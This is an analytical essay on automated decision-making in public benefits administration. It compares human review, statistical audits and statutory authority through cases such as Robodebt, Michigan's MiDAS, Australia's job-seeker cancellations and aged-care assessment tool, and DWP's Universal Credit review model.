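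Automating only approvals still has drawbacks. Applicants whom the model doesn't approve wait longer, and a model trained on past approvals will tend to leave out people like those whom officers used to doubt. A delay is a milder burden than a visa refusal, but it is still a burden, and a computer alone imposes it. Officers also know that the easy cases have already been approved, so they have reason to be suspicious of any file that reaches them. The department could reduce that suspicion by mixing in some files that the model would have approved.

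An approval of a benefit claim can also be partly a refusal. If a computer awards a lower rate of disability benefit than the applicant is entitled to, the office will still record an approval. A rule that lets computers approve benefit claims but not refuse them has to treat any award below the amount claimed as an adverse decision. If the computer approves claims too readily, the office will discover the mistakes later and demand the money back. Some applicants would rather be wrongly refused in March, when they still have their payslips, than receive a bill for a year's supplement the following spring. Any decision to reclaim money that a computer wrongly approved should therefore also go to a person.

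### When the model chooses whom to check

In November 2026 DWP disclosed that it is testing machine learning to help select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff re-examine existing claims for errors and fraud, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Officials take every decision on payment, and a spokesperson promised that a member of staff would always decide the selected cases, but the model still affects which claimants are reviewed.

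That promise covers what happens after selection, but being selected is also a burden. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) argued in *Targeted Case Reviews* that dealing with a review takes work, that many of the claimants are vulnerable, and that the department can refer someone on suspicion of fraud merely for failing to respond. At the time, the department planned to review up to two million people. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. The interviews can show what goes wrong for people, but the sample is too small to show how often.

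Four weeks before the report of the trial, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and with what results for different groups. The minister gave no figures for any group, and answered in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement can be true despite the trial, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, although it may lead to one.

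The best argument for the model is that it could spare people unnecessary reviews. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. At that rate, finding 1,000 errors takes about 4,760 reviews, and some 3,760 of them disturb people whose payments were right. A method that found errors twice as often would need about 2,380 reviews and disturb about 1,380 such people. DWP should publish the comparison when the trial ends, along with the results for different groups. Its permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, has said it will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected.

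An earlier DWP model is a reason to ask for the breakdown by group. It flagged suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans against a first payment. The department's own analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A person decided these cases as well. DWP told MPs that over three years its staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests the model had marked as high-risk, saving less than £5 million. It also said it had no formal programme of random checks on advances, so it cannot easily tell whether the model flagged the right people.

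Data protection law may not cover the selection of claimants for review. Being selected does not change a claimant's legal rights, so they would have to show that it has a "similarly significant" effect. The risk to their income is a fair argument that it does. The *SCHUFA* reasoning helps the claimant only a little, because an official who finds a payment correct after reading the bank statements is not drawing strongly on a score.

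If the effect is significant, the next issue is whether a person meaningfully chooses which claims to review. An official who receives a ranked list and starts at the top does not meet the ICO's criteria, even though the department can truthfully say that the model only assists. An official who opens each file before the letter goes out, and can drop a case, might meet them. Checking the files this way takes a few minutes per claim and could prevent some pointless reviews, such as those where the file already explains an apparent anomaly.

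If the rules apply, DWP must also explain to each person which factors led to their selection. It says some of the criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefits system. It could at least tell claimants that a model helped to choose them, without revealing anything to fraudsters.

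## The case for checking systems instead of single decisions

Someone has to compare many cases to tell whether a model is good at picking claimants for review. A claimant it picked can't tell from her own case, and neither can the official who opens her file. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want public bodies to test a system before they use it and while it is in use. Some add that a rule requiring an official at the end of the process can do harm, because it makes an untested system look safe.

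### Human oversight as false comfort

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions taken "solely" by computer, as Article 22 does, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" involvement. None required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff could oversee the system. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly can't oversee these systems, because they tend to accept wrong outputs and override right ones.

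He also argues that oversight rules shift blame to the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, who had not chosen it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Courts can make a similar mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may, the court should have asked how good the score was. He thinks officials who trust an algorithm only if people constantly override it should improve it or stop using it.

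His alternative would rule out some uses and require an agency to publish a written case for any high-stakes system. For the uses that remain, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the tool is, given what is at stake. It could automate most rule-bound decisions if the tool was reliable, and would leave discretionary ones to people alone if the tool was poor. In the cases between, people would keep deciding without the tool unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would run the experiments first with volunteers and then with its own staff.

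The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would record overrides and check them for racial disparities.

For the housing supplement, this would mean testing the software on real claims before launch. A test on a few dozen payslips might have exposed the confusion between "earned" and "received". But Green lets each agency define what counts as an improvement, and an agency eager to automate could choose a definition that is easy to meet, which is why his requirement of public approval matters.

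### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in the law review article *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against such a right but discusses a case that most readers would take as support for it. Catherine Taylor, a woman from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it.

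Huq argues against relying on human review of single decisions, because reviewers introduce errors as well as correct them. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, which gave judges back much of their discretion, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. Studies of probation officers have found that their overrides made risk scores less accurate. The people who ask for review are also not always the ones the system has wronged. Huq expects money, education and social class to predict who appeals, and some people will win appeals they should have lost. In a welfare programme, those mistaken awards can use up money meant for someone in need.

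He also thinks that correcting cases one at a time can delay repairs to the system. Since any system will get some cases wrong, he cares about whether the system that judged Taylor was flawed. Instead of a right to a human decision, he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the machine could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the usual standards of its industry. He would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical component.

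Much of Huq's evidence concerns predictions of reoffending. Nobody knows whether such a prediction is right when it is made, so a reviewer may have little to add except a hunch, whereas Ruth's reviewer could check a payslip. Huq argues that new facts rarely matter where the law has already fixed which facts count, but Ruth would be correcting the one fact that does count. He accepts that faulty records can cause errors like Taylor's, and such records are common in benefits administration.

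Later writers have developed the argument in different ways. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI. Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) concludes that this right "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity, but argues that the law should find other ways to foster human agency.

### How statistical quality review works

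Large agencies were checking samples of their decisions long before they had machine learning. Suppose the housing office refuses 10,000 claims in a month. Reviewers draw 400 of them at random, decide each one again, and find 24 wrong refusals, or 6%. That suggests about 600 wrong refusals that month, with a true rate between about 4% and 8% after allowing for the usual margin of error. At an hour per case, the review takes 400 hours. In the earlier example, reviewing refusals on request took 500 hours and reached only the people who asked.

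Reviewers should decide each case again without knowing the original result, a method called blind re-decision, because people who know an answer tend to find reasons for it. If the two results differ in a rule-bound case, at least one is wrong. For discretionary decisions, the office must first measure how often experienced officials disagree. A file can also be wrong, as Ruth's was, so for part of the sample someone has to phone the claimant and ask for documents.

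An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 40 of the 400 sampled claimants are disabled and the reviewers find four errors among them, the rate is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. Reviewers can use stratified sampling to draw extra cases from small groups, then weight the results by each group's share of refusals. Suppose disabled people account for a tenth of all refusals, and samples of 300 from each group show error rates of 12% for them and 5% for everyone else. The overall rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 5%, or 5.7%, whereas an unweighted average would give 8.5%. The office can make the same comparison between branches or between versions of its software.

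The results have to reach the people who can act on them. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, recommends prompt feedback on good decisions as well as bad ones, including to the support staff who write drafts. A recurring error may mean the policy itself is unclear.

### Social Security and the veterans' board

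The US Social Security Administration has one of the most developed review programmes. In 2018 about 1,500 of its administrative law judges, who hear appeals mainly about disability benefits, disposed of more than 750,000 cases. In one hearing office, one judge granted 89% of claims and another granted 19%, although their claimants came from the same population. A claimant's chance of success there depended heavily on which human judge heard the case.

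By the early 2000s the agency had learned that its reasons for sending cases back to judges hardly changed over time, and that sending them back had done little to change how judges decided. Its Appeals Council, the internal body above the judges, therefore began to record errors systematically. Staff sorted them into 156 types under ten headings that follow the steps of a disability decision. They now use colour-coded maps to see which offices and issues produce the most errors, and respond with training or clearer rules.

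The council samples decisions at random and by issue, but it may not select them based on which judge made them. In the early 1980s the agency singled out judges who granted many claims, until lawsuits and political anger ended the practice. A quality review that checks only for wrongly granted claims can become a way of cutting benefits.

Judges and their staff can also upload a draft decision to Insight, a program that gives more than 30 kinds of warning. It can flag a citation to a regulation that does not exist, or a finding that someone can do a job when the decision elsewhere records an impairment that rules it out. According to Ho and colleagues, errors and processing times fell after the agency introduced Insight, but nobody had evaluated it rigorously. One of those colleagues, Ray, was previously a senior official in the agency's appeals operation, so this is partly an insider's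 account.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, had a programme that looked equally sound. According to *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions between 2003 and 2016. A team of staff lawyers checked these drafts for legal errors, which the judges could correct before the decisions went out.

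Because decisions were selected for review at random, the programme worked as an experiment. If the lawyers were catching errors that mattered, the courts should have sent back a smaller share of the reviewed decisions. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 cases in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* and found that the reviewed ones fared no better than the rest. They concluded that the board had used the programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

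Meanwhile, the board claimed to be 94% accurate. Ames, who had once run the board's quality review office, called this an "essentially arbitrary number" in a Stanford announcement carried by Medical Xpress (2019). The result is a serious problem for the fourth view, because the board had the random sample, specialist reviewers and feedback that that view's supporters recommend.

### Using AI to scrutinise agencies

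Nicholas Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make this kind of checking much easier. He thinks governments have long needed expertise to deal with complex problems, but expert decisions are hard for courts, legislatures and the public to follow. The law has responded by demanding longer records and more procedure, which people also struggle to follow. In his example, an American agency took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, and its explanation ran to 200 pages.

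Caputo proposes that overseers use AI too. A court or a congressional committee could use it to search a huge record, translate technical passages and find the assumptions a conclusion depends on. For the agency's own AI, he proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that documents each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The law would also define when changing a model amounts to changing the rule it applies, and the agency would have to go through a public procedure before making such a change. In Ruth's case, a programmer could no longer quietly redefine "earned".

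He would also have judges defer to an agency that has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. This is attractive where an agency can issue many refusals with little effort, but it depends heavily on the quality of the audit. If judges had deferred to the veterans' board because of its 94% figure, they would have relied on a number that Ames called arbitrary. Overseers also have to check what their own AI leaves out when it summarises a record.

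### What an average hides

A high accuracy rate does not help someone whose own case was decided wrongly. If the housing system were right about 98% of its 10,000 refusals, 200 people would still be denied money they are legally entitled to.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which people get wrong decisions. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, set up GPT-4o in eight reasonable ways and had each version sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Accuracy against human coding ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. Sorting into 21 topics leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no decision on a benefit, but an office could still change its set-up, report the same accuracy and refuse different people. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label and it differed from the human coding, so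 agreement between systems is weak evidence that they are right.

A tolerable error rate may justify running a system, but it doesn't justify leaving a known error in place. Huq would reply that the law already tolerates errors, since "beyond reasonable doubt" allows for some wrongful convictions. But when a prisoner has new evidence, courts examine it instead of turning the prisoner away by citing the overall conviction error rate.

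An audit can help individuals, but only if the office acts on what it finds. If reviewers find a holiday-pay mistake in a sample of 400 claims, the office can reopen every claim with the same mistake, including those of the nine in ten people who never complain. Someone whose problem is unique, such as a mistyped date of birth, may never turn up in a sample and still needs a person they can ask for help. Offices therefore need both audits and staff who can look at individual cases.

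### Who checks the auditors

Agencies have an incentive to mark their own work generously. They report the results to the people who fund them, and the reviewers may be colleagues of those they review. Agencies also choose the measure. Yorke raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% by leaving out the questions on which the eight versions disagreed, without changing any answers. Ho and colleagues warn that reviewers under pressure to report good figures may relax the standard they apply while the official one stays the same. Outsiders may be more independent but have less expertise.

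In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus therefore want agencies to disclose enough for judges, policymakers and the public to check the results. Agencies could release the sampled decisions, with names removed, so that researchers can repeat the review. Legal theory may be moving in the same direction. *The New Due Process* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, forthcoming 2027), an article about American civil courts, argues that due process should cover how institutions manage accuracy across all their cases, as well as the rights of each litigant.

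The veterans' board already had an outside auditor, the usual remedy for lenient self-assessment. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the board for how it chose its samples and calculated its accuracy. By 2005 the Department of Veterans Affairs had taken steps to correct this, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005). The random-selection experiment covers mostly the years after that, and the reviews still made no measurable difference. After the researchers published their findings, GAO examined the programme again and told the board to address gaps in it.

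An auditor who checks only the agency's method can miss a programme that does nothing. An auditor-general should draw a separate sample, have independent experts decide the cases again, and compare the error rate they find with the agency's. An ombudsman receives complaints from people affected by decisions. These complaints are a poor guide to how common an error is, but a single letter about holiday pay can show an auditor what to look for. Both offices can usually only make recommendations, so a duty to reopen the affected claims has to come from legislation or a court.

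## Whether statutory authority prevents wrongful automation

Supporters of express statutory authority expect it to keep public bodies from introducing bad systems. Four well-documented failures, three in Australia and one in Michigan, had different legal bases, so comparing them gives some idea of the law's effect. People studied them because they went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often authorised systems fail. An audit of three Swedish systems that mostly worked partly corrects for this.

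### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's welfare agency compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with the tax office's yearly figures. By law, benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but if a person did not produce payslips, often from years earlier, the agency divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose Dan earns A$1,300 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. He then loses his job and draws unemployment benefit for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that he earns nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The computer spreads Dan's A$16,900 in earnings evenly across the year, which gives A$650 a fortnight. That is A$500 over the limit, so it calculates that he was overpaid A$300 in each fortnight on benefit. This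 produces a debt of A$3,900, although he owes nothing. The agency often added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the bill to A$4,290.

Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never varies, but the pay of people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year varies almost by definition.

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act authorised the use of the computer, but the agency had no legal basis for treating an average as proof of what someone earned. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the Act and would need legislation. The Royal Commission found that the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left this out. The requirement for legislation therefore did not stop the scheme, because officials avoided it by not mentioning it.

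Claimants who appealed could win, but their wins did not help anyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not establish a debt and that the agency had to prove what it claimed. The agency accepted the result for those claimants but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. Carney's level did not publish, so other claimants and their advisers never saw his reasoning. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not challenge the scheme's legality, and the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

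In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the agency reduced it to zero before a judge could rule. The government conceded that November in a case brought by Deanna Amato. It stopped relying on averages alone and, the following year, promised refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the class action settlement in 2021, recorded that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

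### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made the same mistake with averages at about the same time, and accused people of fraud as a result. In October 2013 its unemployment agency switched on a system called MiDAS, which spread the wages employers had reported for each quarter evenly over 13 weeks and compared the result with what each person had reported week by week. When the figures differed, it sent the person a short questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. If they did not reply within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, in addition to repayment, so a US$1,000 overpayment could become a US$5,000 debt before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

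Michigan's employment statute allowed these penalties only for deliberate false statements and did not mention computers. The agency relied on its ordinary power to decide fraud cases, so MiDAS tests the view that existing powers are enough. That power was adequate for an official who had evidence of what a claimant intended, but the program had only a payroll figure and an unanswered questionnaire, neither of which was evidence of intent.

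The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The computer alone had made 40,195 of them, and about 34,000 of those (85%) were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. An earlier review of a smaller batch had found a 93% error rate among fully automated findings. Both rates in the later review are unacceptably high for fraud findings, but the gap between them may overstate or understate what staff added, because staff may have seen different kinds of cases.

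Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings on its own that year. In a 2017 settlement it agreed to review past findings and refund money. People who wanted compensation for lost homes or ruined credit had to keep litigating. The state argued that Grant Bauserman and others had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019. The state then argued that nobody could claim damages from it for a denial of due process. In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could seek damages when the state took their property without the due process that Michigan's constitution guarantees. The state settled for US$20 million that autumn.

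### The law changed and the software did not

Australians on unemployment benefit must keep appointments, apply for jobs and meet other obligations. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, people who repeatedly fail to do so collect demerits and can end up in a "penalty zone". The first failure in that zone costs them a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third ends the payment. They must then wait four weeks and apply again. At 2025 rates the wait costs them roughly A$1,430 to A$1,670, and their income is already below the poverty line.

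An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment at once. Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the head of the employment department "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

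The software went on cancelling payments as before. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost their payments in this way before the department paused the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people then had their payments cancelled automatically under a neighbouring section, where the department did not pause cancellations until September, bringing the total to 1,009. Some of them would probably have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, but nobody can now say how many because no official did.

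The system had express authority under section 6A, which also covered Robodebt. Australian courts have not settled whether a program can exercise a discretion under such a section. That question did not arise here because the program had no step at which a person or the program itself considered the individual case. A human official also took part in every cancellation, but the screen prompted the official only about the excuse.

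In the Ombudsman's account, this happened mostly because of assumptions about what others knew. The employment department's policy team had asked for the amendment to give existing practice better legal support. It thought the lawyers knew that cancellation was automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood that the new wording did not support automation. In April 2021, before the bill reached parliament, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that it intended no change to processes. Services Australia raised nothing further and could produce no record of its own analysis.

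Quality checks missed the fault for the same reason. Reviewers compared decisions with internal guidance that nobody had updated, and staff tested new software releases against business rules that still reflected the old Act. Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman thought that the draft was enough to act on and that the department, by waiting, had passed the risk of being wrong to the job seekers.

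Parliament had foreseen some of this danger, and the same 2022 Act required the department's head to make a "digital protections framework" covering natural justice, bias, privacy and other matters. Officials drafted one but postponed it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would fit a government-wide policy still being prepared. More than three years later, the framework had not been made. Parliament had set no deadline for it, and the department was allowed to use the software without it.

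In a review finished in June 2025, the consultants Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of decisions from the system in its current form. They examined whether the coded rules traced back to the law, but not partner agencies' systems or the human decisions, according to the employment department (DEWR)'s *Statement from the Secretary in response to the independent assurance review*.

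The remedy was slow as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), in December 2025, a year after the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy body, had complained about the cancellations. ACOSS (2025) reported that the Ombudsman found the government's approach to putting things right for the people affected was not fair. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). The government also set aside A$44 million to fix the system, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

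Software can also apply a correct rule to an incomplete record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong* describes the case of Mr D, who had asked a tribunal to review the refusal of his protection visa. The tribunal sent the case back to the immigration department for a fresh decision. A second tribunal ruling then found nothing left to review because the first had sent the case back. Someone entered in the department's records only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. Under the migration regulations, that entry automatically ended the temporary visa that let Mr D stay in Australia while he waited.

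### An algorithm that assessors may not override

In the job-seeker case, software ignored a discretion that the law had created, whereas in Australian aged care the government removed discretion by design. Since November 2025 an assessor has interviewed each older person who wants help at home and entered the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The eight funding levels are worth from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. A mistake of one level can change a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

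The legal basis is section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, which requires officials to set funding levels by the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law show that an official called an assessment delegate formally takes the decision. Under the assessors' manual for 1 November 2025, overrides were allowed only for a few routes, such as end-of-life care and residential care, and assessors were not to use them to move anyone from one ongoing home-support level to another. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had decided in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override.

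Scarr argued in *Senate Speech* that the ban on assessors overriding the result appears in a user guide, not in the rules themselves. If so, the department could restore the override by rewriting the guide. The Ombudsman, however, concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result, in which case restoring the override would require legislation.

The government defends the design on grounds of equal treatment. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that a human always does the clinical assessment, that the software applies the same rules to everyone, and that a delegate signs off the result. A uniform rule is appealing, given how much American disability judges differ from one another and how limited money for home care is. But uniform treatment is fair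 only if the rule measures need reasonably well, and the delegate's signature adds nothing if the delegate cannot refuse to sign.

The evidence that the rule measures need is thin. The department ran a three-month pilot in 2023 that collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the data, judged only whether it was good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions. They considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without directly affecting funding, and excluded from their review whether it could replace a human decision-maker. They also found that under 3% of participants had completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them, and that assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the pilot.

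The Hindustan Times article also faults the method because experts estimated how much support each set of answers implied. Ideally, designers would have recorded what care people received and how well they did, then identified which answers predicted this. The tool also draws on 11 tests, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, felt "fury" at seeing it turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

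Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests for review in the roughly seven months since November 2025, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about ten times the earlier monthly rate. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 of the original decisions and varied or set aside 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 requests, so the published figures leave 65 unexplained.

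Of the 224 requests with a recorded result on the merits, 59% led to a change, which is 22% of all 606 requests. Neither figure measures the tool's error rate, because people who think their result is badly wrong are the most likely to make a request. The 215 withdrawals could include people who gave up as well as people whose problem was solved another way.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the assessment tool among several features of the programme that too often sped up older people's decline.

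In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the Robodebt inquiry's two recommendations on automation. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department cited its pilot and more than 200,000 later assessments as evidence of testing. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports an admission at a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before rollout. Both accounts could be true if the department tested the questions but not the finished algorithm under the law that made it binding.

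Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, was even more critical of the legal work. According to Orange City Life, a local newspaper, he wrote that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework and perhaps still did not. His report establishes bad administration, but he did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or estimate how often they were wrong. The report also includes individual cases. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the report, one family told him that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite extensive needs.

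Anderson made ten recommendations, including one to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" that recommendation. It pointed to a narrower route for complex cases, which the government had announced ten days before the report and expects to open in January 2027. Ministers have also promised an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of 2027.

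### The override bill

The Senate had already passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill on 2 July 2026. The Greens, the Coalition and independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Greens celebrated its passage as a defeat for the government in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and offer reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the government responded with human intervention in "outlier" cases, while providers wanted professional judgement in every case.

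On 18 August the Senate went further and called on the government to abolish the tool, which it described as untested and structurally flawed. In the motion, printed in the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), the Senate objected especially to low assessments for people with mental health conditions, cognitive problems and frailty. No published comparison establishes whether these low assessments are connected to the limited pilot data on depression and memory. A Senate motion does not bind the government, and a bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

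In November a Senate committee was still asking for an immediate amendment to let clinicians override the algorithms. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story, this was one of 19 recommendations in the committee's interim report, and the committee extended its inquiry by a year. In the meantime, Liao reports, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the final funding. This is a bad compromise because an assessor who thinks the result is wrong has a reason to describe the person as frailer than they are. The record then doesn't show the disagreement that a reviewer would most want to see.

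An override would not end the shortage behind the dispute. According to Head Topics, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. An assessor who moves one person up that queue moves others down, and unless someone monitors how overrides are used, people with persuasive families may do best. This is the government's strongest reason for caution about a general power to override, but it doesn't justify requiring a delegate to sign a particular result they know is wrong.

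### Authorised systems that mostly worked

Since July 2018, Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act has given authorities one of the broadest permissions anywhere to automate decisions, without limiting it to particular subjects. In *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, learner's driving permits and individuals' annual income tax assessments. It concluded that automation had made the work more efficient and the decisions more uniform.

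The auditors criticised the agencies for afterwards doing too little to check whether the automated decisions were correct, and for letting the computer decide some cases with a high risk of error that an official should have examined. The finding of success therefore rests more on speed, cost and equal treatment than on a measured error rate.

The statute probably explains little of the difference between Sweden and Robodebt. Swedish agencies use decades-old population and income registers, and taxpayers can correct the pre-filled figures on their return before the assessment. Dan received his figures years late, together with a bill. Most applications for parental benefit and learner's permits are also approved, so a typical mistake costs the state money and gives nobody a reason to sue.

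Even in Sweden, the permission to automate decisions does not cover every use of a computer that affects claimants. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed a model that the Social Insurance Agency used to choose which parents to investigate over benefits for looking after a sick child. They found that it disproportionately flagged women, people from migrant backgrounds and people on low incomes. Like DWP's selection of cases for review, choosing whom to investigate is not itself a decision on anyone's benefit.

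### What the legal basis changed

| System | Legal position | Fault | People affected | How it came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Act allowed computer decisions; nothing allowed averaging | Yearly income spread over fortnights | About 433,000 | Claimants' appeals and lawsuits | Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Ordinary power to penalise deliberate fraud | Fraud inferred from averages and silence | About 34,000 wrong findings by computer alone | Claimants' lawsuit | Refunds, then US$20 million |
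| Job-seeker compliance, Australia, 2022–2024 | Act allowed computer decisions and required discretion | Automatic cancellation | 1,009 | Outside lawyers, by chance | Pause, then a remediation plan criticised as unfair |
| Integrated Assessment Tool, Australia, since 2025 | Act and rules prescribe the method | No power to correct a wrong result | Unknown; 989 review requests by early June 2026 | Complaints from older people and advocates | Narrow review route from January 2027 |

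A strict requirement for express authority might have stopped MiDAS, because the agency would have had to ask legislators to let a computer find that a person had lied, and someone would probably have asked how it would do that. The requirement would have done less to stop Robodebt, because section 6A already gave general permission to automate decisions. A narrower provision, limited to named decisions and stating what counts as evidence of earnings, would have forced the government to disclose its use of averaging. But the government's own lawyers had already told it to legislate, and it went ahead without doing so.

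The crucial task in the job-seeker case was comparing the code with the Act each time either changed, which no drafting rule covers. Someone has to do this and be able to stop the software if the two no longer match. The department's internal checks could not do this because they treated existing practice as the standard. If the authorisation had lapsed after each relevant amendment until a named official certified the software again, the department would have had to make the comparison. Parliament should also have made the missing digital protections framework a condition of running the system, so that the permission began only when the framework did.

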